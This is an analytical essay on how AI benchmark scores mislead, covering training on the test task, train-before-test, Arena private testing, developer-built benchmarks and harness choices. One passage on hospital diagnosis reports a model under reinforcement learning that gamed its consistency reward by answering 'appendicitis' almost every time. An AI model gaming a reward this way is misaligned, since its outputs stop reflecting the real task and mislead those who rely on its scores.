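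A reader may also take a high score on a coding benchmark to mean that the model is good at programming in general. How well the score supports that conclusion depends on how closely the model's training matched the benchmark. In this case, a model that has practised the task does resemble a pupil whose special class rehearsed the exam.

### Practising for the kind of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation training on the test task. The developer uses only knowledge of what kind of question is coming. In training on the test data, which researchers agree is wrong, the model sees the actual questions before the test. The developers of the Qwen models mixed instructions and answers into the text their models first learned from. Those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text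 to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

*Made in Hungary* (2026), a review of how developers evaluated three sets of Hungarian language models, describes two cases that it treats as contamination. The developers of one model, CHATPULI, put 7,344 prompts from a Hungarian benchmark into its training data and acknowledged that this explained part of its improvement. The developers of the OTP models tested them on forum comments and news articles similar to their training data, while competing models may have learned from quite different text. The second case is closer to training on the test task, and it also resembles an evaluator setting an exam from the class's own exercise books.

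To find out how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models from 2021 to 2024. Base models have learned to continue text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Anyone can download these models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest model had 70 billion of them. The main benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems that take several steps.

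Developers' reports began to mention training of this kind in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. Newer models might do better simply because they had used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

*A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε*

to the scores on each benchmark. Its symbols are:

- *A*, the model's accuracy, or the share of questions it answers correctly
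- *C*, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training, estimated as six times its parameters times the number of words and word fragments it learned from
- *c_e*, the point on the scale of log *C* at which models begin to do better than guessing
- *α*, how fast accuracy rises with log *C* beyond that point
- *N*, which is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others
- *θ*, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power
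- *r*, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 when there are four options
- *ε*, whatever the rest of the equation fails to explain.

The "max" keeps the prediction for models below the threshold at the level of guessing. If α were 0.15 (an invented value) for every tenfold increase in computing power, an older model with 100 times the threshold amount would score 0.25 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.55 on MMLU. With the researchers' θ of 0.073, a newer model with the same computing power would score about 0.62.

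On GSM8K, θ was 0.191, so the newer models led by 19 percentage points. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero.

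This alone does not show that practice caused the original lead, since the newer models could have differed from the older ones in many other ways. The researchers therefore copied the older models, which a school cannot do with its pupils, gave the copies one round of the task training and left the originals alone. Each trained model had an identical untrained counterpart, so there was no selection bias. The trained copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. When the researchers then trained both groups on the task, the lead disappeared again.

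| Gap in percentage points | Benchmark | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Trained copies and originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained copies and originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older chat models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Newer and older chat models | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |
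| Newer and older base models | MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older base models | MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The 36 chat models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they are closer to what people actually use. On the harder tests in the last two rows, equal training removed only a third of the gap for MMLU Pro and a fifth for MATH Level 5. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro, whose questions have ten options, because most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remainder could have been chance.

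### Was the lead real?

If a short course of training removes a lead, the lead took little training to acquire, but it may still have been a real difference in skill. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems may well learn some mathematics. The What Works Clearinghouse accepts tests of the alphabet for a similar reason. On GSM8K, the newer models may have been better at school mathematics because they had practised more.

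On MMLU, there is better evidence that the newer models' lead came from familiarity with the format. In the usual version, a model is given four lettered options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, it is given only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The questions and answers are the same, but the model needs no experience of lettered options. In this version, the lead shrank to less than a point.

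The researchers also made the reverse change. ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use the cloze format, in which newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats. The researchers conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, rather than because they know more.

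In education, Gilbert and Soland found no general sign that familiar formats inflate the results of evaluators' tests. Format probably matters less for pupils because most of them have seen a multiple-choice question before. Some of the base models had seen so few that the smaller ones tended to answer "A" whatever the question. An unfamiliar format can reduce such a model to guessing, while a pupil might lose only a mark or two.

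The extra training also changed which developer seemed to have the best models. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at any given amount of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computing power. Individual models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. The original ranking was therefore a poor guide to the developers' training methods, because it mostly reflected which models had already practised multiple choice.

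### Giving every model the same lessons

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose train-before-test, in which every model gets the same task-specific training before researchers compare the scores. They do not propose a ban on such training, because outsiders usually can't tell what a model learned from. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

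In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether different benchmarks rank models in a more similar order when every model is first trained for each benchmark. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, drawn from six families. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on up to 50,000 practice questions published with it, then gave all the copies the test. This produced 1,464 trained models.

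They measured the similarity with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. If both rankings put the same model of a pair ahead, the pair agrees. Leaving ties aside,

*τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.*

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings −1 and unrelated rankings about 0. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they order two pairs the same way and one pair differently, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

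The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Of the 1,830 possible pairs among the 61 models, two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 in opposite orders without the training and about 220 with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without the training, with a τ of 0.55, so even a reader who cared only about mathematics could have got quite different rankings from them. With the training, their τ rose to 0.84.

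Rankings can agree and still be wrong, for example if the extra training rewards some irrelevant quality in every benchmark. The researchers therefore also ranked the models as they were before the extra training, by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average τ of 0.78, so the training probably revealed a difference that already existed. For models that had learned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. The researchers put this down to instruction training, which tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

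The figure of 0.76 probably overstates how well the method separates close rivals. The largest of the 61 models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any sound test would rank the largest higher. Developers usually compare their model with a few others of similar strength, which are much harder to rank.

### When there is no training set

Many newer benchmarks come without practice questions, and scores can depend heavily on what evaluators use instead. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked problems. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Two evaluators could both give every model equal training and still disagree because they chose different material.

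Wang and Heckel's alternative, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The model first tries one question with a known answer many times and earns a reward for each correct answer, which teaches it what an answer should look like. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the solutions. It answers each question 32 times, and answers that match the most common one earn the reward. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

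Training on the test questions, even without the solutions, could give models an unfair advantage on those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to particular questions. Changing the question used in the first stage changed the accuracy by less than a point. In one test the method took 6.6 times as long as simply running the benchmark, while ordinary training on worked examples took 32 times as long.

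They then used it on models that other researchers had trained to reason better. On MATH500, the reported scores were 0.6 per cent for a base version of Llama with three billion parameters and 50 per cent for a version with extra reasoning training. After both were trained for the task, they scored 40.5 and 46.3 per cent, so the gap fell from 49 points to 6. Variants of a larger Qwen model had led their base version by an average of 27 points, and this lead nearly vanished too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, was the exception and stayed ahead, so some training evidently gives a model more than familiarity with the task.

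Part of the shrinkage may, however, come from a change in test setup, which could also have raised the base models' scores. The scores before practice came from earlier papers, which used their own prompts and settings, while Wang and Heckel produced the later scores themselves.

A model can also score below its ability because the task is unfamiliar. On a set of hospital cases, a small Gemma model chose the right diagnosis 21.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, and 42.3 per cent after practice. Two Qwen models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. The stage with a known answer was essential here. When the researchers left it out for another model, that model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its answers, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward.

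The method does not yet suit many benchmarks that developers compete on. Two correct computer programs can look completely different, so a majority vote is a poor guide to whether code works. Wang and Heckel have also not tried it on tasks where a model must take a series of actions and respond to what it finds.

### Closed models and finished products

Outsiders can give equal training only to models they can retrain. Many companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface, and some don't easily allow customers to train the model further. Zhang and colleagues say the problem then lies with the company, and hope their method will give companies a reason to open up their models. That may be fair, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare two closed models today. A developer with its own benchmark usually can't give every model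 equal training either, because it can retrain its own model but not its rivals'.

Any model can be given a few solved examples in the prompt, but this is a weak substitute for training on the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included five such examples from the start in their tests on MMLU and GSM8K, and the newer models still led by 7 and 19 points, respectively.

A more basic objection is that buyers may not care how a model would do after equal training, because they pay for the product as it is. If a model is good at repairing software because its developer trained it heavily on software repairs, a company with software to repair benefits from that training. Comparing models only after equal training would remove an advantage that matters to the company.

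Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend publishing both kinds of score. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang explains that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while train-before-test shows which tends to adapt best to new data. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records would want the second score, while a company that will use a model unchanged needs the first, but from a test that resembles its own work.

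The ordinary score is most likely to mislead a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark. Suppose two models would be equally good at a company's programming tasks, but one was trained on the benchmark's format and scores 10 points higher. The company would be wrong to pay extra for that model, even though its score is accurate. This is another form of over-alignment. In education, it arises when evaluators write a test to match what was taught, but an AI developer can also train a model to match the test.

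### Entering the best of many versions

Selection can also happen after training, when a developer decides which version of its model to enter. A pupil chooses a special class before taking the exam, but a developer may be able to test ten versions and publish only the highest score.

As with researchers who keep trying new versions of their own method, the best score may be partly luck. If the ten versions are equally good and their chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score.) With more versions, the expected excess keeps growing, but slowly:

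| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | If the standard error is 5 points | If it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

A dispute about this broke out in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors to its website type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, taking into account the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 per cent of the votes between them.

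In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of their models on the site at once, under false names, without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found no such versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could do this.

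In their simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single entry would have. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a gain of about 100 points for ten versions. They also ran a small test on the site by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

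LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The platform says the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied, and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also says that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that such testing was open to every developer. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports a further reply that developers cannot choose which score to disclose, because the site lists only the models they release.

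Both sides have a point about the identical copies. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of roughly 11, so a 17-point difference could easily arise by chance. But chance differences like this are why selecting the highest score inflates the result. The reply about disclosure does not settle much either, since a developer who sees all the scores can release the highest-scoring version.

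The two estimates of the gain also conflict less than they seem to. The platform's estimate of 11 points matches the table's figure for 50 equal versions with a standard error of 5 points, which is reasonable for a few thousand votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a spread in scores of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce with that many votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between versions. Only the companies and the platform can know whether the versions that companies test differ by that much.

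If they do, the developer that releases the best one has a model that voters really prefer. The Decoder reported that the platform's operators consider it "a positive thing" if the tests help models suit millions of people. The ranking is still unfair to a rival that enters a single version without trying out others first. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can finish ahead of a stronger one this way.

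More votes reduce the part of the gain that is due to luck. If the winning version collects 2,000 votes before its release and 2,000 afterwards, and the site counts them all equally, the expected excess from luck halves. Counting only the later votes would remove it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the platform's rules as of April 2026, still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. A released model's score is now preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes.

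The rules also let the platform share conversations from these tests with developers, who can then train their models on the test task. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI grader and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results correlate at 98.6 per cent with those of the Arena, but most of the models used to calculate that correlation had not been trained for it in this way.

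Llama 4 shows how much a version made for the test can differ from the one people get. Willison (2025) quotes the platform as saying that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The platform then added the downloadable version. Under the 2026 rules, a developer who wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

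Both sides of the dispute had a commercial interest in it. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The platform has a growing business to protect. Its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

On its own benchmark, a developer can privately test as many versions of a model as it likes, and no new votes arrive later to correct the score. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and the models complete about half of them. The standard error is then about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of ten equally good versions would score about 5.4 points too high if their errors were independent. But versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which reduces the advantage. If the errors of all entrants, including rivals, correlate at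 0.8, the best of the ten has an advantage of about 2.4 points over an equally good rival that was entered once. Running the winning version again on the same 200 tasks would not remove all of this advantage, because some of it comes from tasks that happened to suit that version, so the developer would need new tasks.

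## How often do AI developers' own benchmarks put their own models first, and why?

When an AI company releases a model, it usually announces the model's scores on benchmarks it chose. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 different benchmarks in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of these benchmarks themselves, and scored their own models on them. OpenAI alone promoted ten of its own.

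Nineteen of the 36 developers' own benchmarks (53 per cent) dated from 2025, compared with 28 per cent of all the benchmarks in the survey. Baack and colleagues conclude that the practice is growing. They may well be right, but one year of announcements is weak evidence of a trend. A developer starts reporting its new benchmark at once and may soon drop it if nobody else takes it up, so developers' own benchmarks would tend to look recent in any year. Some do catch on. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults that OpenAI released in 2024, was the seventh most popular benchmark in the survey.

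Readers can rarely compare two companies' announcements, because the companies report different tests. For 146 of the 231 benchmarks (63.2 per cent), only one developer reported scores, and 89 appeared in only one release. Developers' use of their own benchmarks explains only a small part of this, since at least 110 of the 146 were made by someone other than the developer reporting them.

A developer can make its model look better than it is by choosing which of other people's benchmarks to report, even if every test is fair. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each leads on 10 of 20 benchmarks. If each developer reports only the 10 that its own model led on, both will seem to have the best model. Makers of education programmes can get the same effect by not publishing disappointing trials.

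The survey shows how common developer-made benchmarks are, but not how often they favour their developers' models. Finding that out requires looking at the rankings that developers published when they launched the benchmarks.

### Who came first in six launches

Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's long answer sticks to the document supplied with the question. Google's own Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking, according to the review article *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) thank the Gemini team for support and access to models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) later combined an updated version of the benchmark with tests of web search, recall of facts and answering questions about images.

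OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with real prices attached. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 220 of these tasks. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of science problems, some in the style of school olympiads and some taken from research.

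In all six launches, the builder ranked its own models against at least one rival's. These six are only some of the launches of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

| Benchmark | Builder, date of paper | First place | Score | Whose model led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Google, January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | Builder's |
| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% of coding jobs | Rival's |
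| PaperBench | OpenAI, April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | Rival's |
| GDPval | OpenAI, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties against experts | Rival's |
| FACTS Leaderboard | Google, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | Builder's |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 77% olympiad, 25% research | Builder's |

The developer's own model came first on three benchmarks. On three others, all built by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's Claude models came first.

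Builders could have had an advantage even with an even split, because a company with several competitors should win less than half the time. Four of the launches (PaperBench, GDPval, the FACTS Leaderboard and FrontierScience) tested models from four companies. If the companies were equally good, the builder would win one of the four on average, and it won two. It would win two or more by luck about 26 per cent of the time, so these results are compatible with a sizeable advantage or with none.

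Companies may also shelve benchmarks on which their own models do badly. OpenAI evidently published three such benchmarks. Its record looks very different from that of the schizophrenia drug trials, in which the sponsor's drug nearly always won.

### Did the builder simply have the best model?

A builder whose model comes first may have made a friendly benchmark or a good model. To tell these apart, one needs an estimate of each model's ability from other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculated such estimates from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

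*expected score = σ(α(C − D)),*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

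On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, well below OpenAI's o1 at 2.28, yet it beat o1 on PaperBench by 21.0 to 13.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, yet Opus 4.1, a slightly later version of Opus 4, beat GPT-5 on GDPval. So OpenAI's models lost on OpenAI's benchmarks to models that seemed to be seven to nine months behind them overall. Ho and colleagues made their estimates in late 2025, after these launches, but rated the same or nearly the same versions of the models.

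Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released. OpenAI didn't necessarily put its own models at a disadvantage, because Claude models tend to be strong at programming and a single number hides such differences between models. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models higher.

A separate test supports the PaperBench result. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), where agents try to reproduce astrophysics papers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first of seven models with a score of 22 per cent, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are later than the ones in PaperBench, so the comparison is not the same, but the result suggests that Claude models were good at reproducing research regardless of who wrote the test.

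The two most recent wins by builders are harder to check, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are too new for the estimates of Ho and colleagues. But each company did test the other's models. On the 100 olympiad problems in OpenAI's FrontierScience, GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 76 per cent, a difference of one problem. On Google's FACTS Leaderboard, which measures factual accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 7.0 points, but the ranking did not include the newer GPT-5.2. The two results are compatible, because the benchmarks test different skills and the comparisons involve different OpenAI models.

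### Which tasks count, and how

A developer can affect a benchmark's ranking by choosing which tasks to include. In GDPval, the professionals tended to prefer Claude's documents for their formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 also did better on tasks involving only text, and Claude on those involving PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. A GDPval with fewer slides and more plain text might have put GPT-5 first. OpenAI chose tasks that reflected office work, and its own model lost, so it is unlikely to have picked them to suit that model.

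The FACTS Leaderboard averages four parts with equal weight, and the size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead depends heavily on one of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a document | 69.0 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Questions about images | 46.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| Recall of facts | 76.4 | 63.2 | 55.8 |
| Web search | 83.8 | 63.9 | 77.7 |
| Average | 68.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 |

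Recall of facts accounts for about three-quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5. Without that part, the lead would shrink from 7.0 points to 2.5. Google had a reasonable case for including it, since the questions reflect what many users want to know and Wikipedia contains the answers, but another company could reasonably leave it out because a model that can search the web has less need to remember such facts.

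The scoring rule also affects which model comes first. Cheng and colleagues score each model by the share of all questions it answers correctly, so declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. They acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under this rule. In the web search part, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4 per cent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22.2 per cent. On the questions each model attempted, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first, with 89.7 per cent correct, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked fourth, with 87.6 per cent.

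Something similar happens with images. An answer counts as accurate if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 3 Pro covered more of the essential facts than any other model, but three versions of GPT-5 contradicted known facts less often. Someone checking a legal document might care more about contradictions than about completeness. Google published all these figures, so readers can rank the models by whichever measure suits them, though most will probably see only the average.

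Google also used Gemini models to write some of the questions and grade answers, which could introduce a bias of its own.

### Keeping the questions that one's own model gets wrong

Builders want a difficult benchmark, so they often test draft questions on a model and discard the ones it answers correctly. The model available to them is usually their own, which can put it at a disadvantage because the remaining questions are ones it got wrong.

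Suppose a developer drafts 1,000 questions and discards the 500 that its old model answers correctly. The developer's new model and a rival's model could each answer 700 of the original 1,000 correctly. But a new version tends to get the same questions right as the old one, so the new model's 700 include 450 of the discarded questions, while the rival's include only 400. On the remaining 500, the new model scores 50 per cent (250 correct) and the rival 60 per cent (300 correct), even though they did equally well on the full set.

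OpenAI used its own models to filter problems for FrontierScience. If an internal model solved an olympiad problem, its writer had to change it. If a model did well on a research problem, OpenAI discarded the problem or had it substantially rewritten. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmark to be biased against these models. GPT-5.2 still came first, so its lead might have been larger on unfiltered problems.

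The web search part of FACTS may show how much a developer can handicap its own models by removing questions they answer correctly. For some questions, Google's question writers checked that Gemini 1.5 could not find the answer even with a search engine. For others, Google discarded whatever Gemini could answer with web search. Finally, it removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Among the 15 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed first on documents and images and second on recall, but 13th on web search, where Gemini 2.5 Flash came last.

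The filter may not be the only reason. All the models had to use the Brave search engine, and the older Gemini models may have been worse at using it. Gemini 3 Pro came first under the same conditions, so a builder can handicap its older models without much harm to a far better new one.

Google avoided the problem in the recall part by filtering the questions with five models whose weights anyone can download. Cheng and colleagues say they wanted to keep the filter separate from the commercial models they planned to rank. Any developer could do the same, though such a filter may still penalise other models that make mistakes similar to those of the filtering models.

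### How the builder runs its own model and its rivals'

A model's score also depends on its harness, the set of prompts, tools, time limits and settings with which the builder runs it. When OpenAI ran PaperBench with the standard harness, many agents stopped work too early. A second harness kept an agent going until its time ran out. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, this raised o1's score from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, which is more than Claude had scored in the standard harness. OpenAI could have advertised that figure as a win for its own model, but Starace and colleagues named Claude as the best agent in their summary.

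In GDPval, OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own website or app to include a new feature for creating files. It gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and several extra software libraries. Running Claude in Anthropic's product resembles the suggestion that a drug company should use a competitor's drug as the competitor recommends. But because the models worked under different conditions, part of the gap between them may come from the software around them. The comparison is fair for a buyer of the finished products.

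OpenAI could also improve its own model's setup after seeing the model's mistakes. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, and many of its slides had serious formatting errors. In what they describe as a separate experiment on GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images and check the layouts. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's success rate against the human experts rose by five percentage points. A developer that tuned only its own model's setup and put the result in the main ranking could gain five points without changing the model.

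The professionals who judged the work were not told which model had produced it, but they may have guessed. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. It is unclear which model, if any, benefited.

The amount of computing a model may use before answering is another setting. Wang and colleagues ran the other reasoning models at "high" effort but GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". More effort raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5 to 77.1 per cent on the olympiad problems and from 18 to 25 per cent on the research problems. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro by only one point, so the extra effort could have decided first place. If "high" was the most that the rivals offered, OpenAI ran each model at its highest setting, but a customer would still want to know what the extra effort cost.

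Testing models under identical conditions can still produce odd results. Google gave every model in the web search part the same search engine and the same description of how to use it. GPT-5.1 scored 62.4 per cent there, 15 points below the older GPT-5, and was 12 points behind it across all four parts. Ho and colleagues regarded the two as about equally capable. GPT-5.1 may really be worse at these tasks, or Google may have used a setting that did not suit it, a problem OpenAI would be better able than Google to notice.

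A developer may also use different versions of its model for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. Suppose one version scores 80 per cent in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores the reverse. A company that reports the better score each time will advertise 80 per cent in both, although no customer can get a model that scores 80 per cent in both.

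Finally, the builder sees the tasks before anyone else. Google and OpenAI each withhold some of their questions so that developers cannot train models on them, but each company can still see its own. Kaggle, which runs the FACTS tests, belongs to Google. A builder can keep its model developers away from the questions, but outsiders cannot check whether it has.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can have early access to a benchmark someone else wrote. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for it. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then used o3's FrontierMath result as evidence that the model was a breakthrough. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise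 not to train the model on the problems.

Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They do not show that OpenAI broke its promise, and o3's score may have been sound. But readers of the announcement did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test, so they had no reason to ask about the company's access to it.

OpenAI could have gained an advantage even if it kept the promise, by training its model on the same kind of mathematics or choosing the version that did best on the problems. A rival that first sees the benchmark on publication day can't do either beforehand.

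FrontierMath would count as a developer's benchmark under the rule that Wolf and colleagues applied to education studies, which is based on who paid, but not under Evidence for ESSA's rule, which is based on who wrote the test. The funding rule seems better for AI benchmarks, because a funder can get access to the questions and influence what they cover.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for long-term funding of AI evaluation outside the leading laboratories and name Epoch AI among the organisations that already do some of this work. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, so moving evaluation out of the laboratories is not enough if a laboratory still pays for the test and can see the problems.

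### Do developers overstate their scores?

Two checks by Epoch AI are more reassuring. In the first, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It compared the scores the developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
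| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its result by roughly four to six points for the difference to be significant. Leaving out Mistral's figure, which came from another evaluator with the company's approval, developers reported seven scores themselves. Six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points upward. If upward and downward differences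 were equally likely, six or more of seven would be upward about 6 per cent of the time. Developers may therefore overstate their scores slightly, perhaps by choosing favourable settings, but large exaggerations are unlikely on this benchmark.

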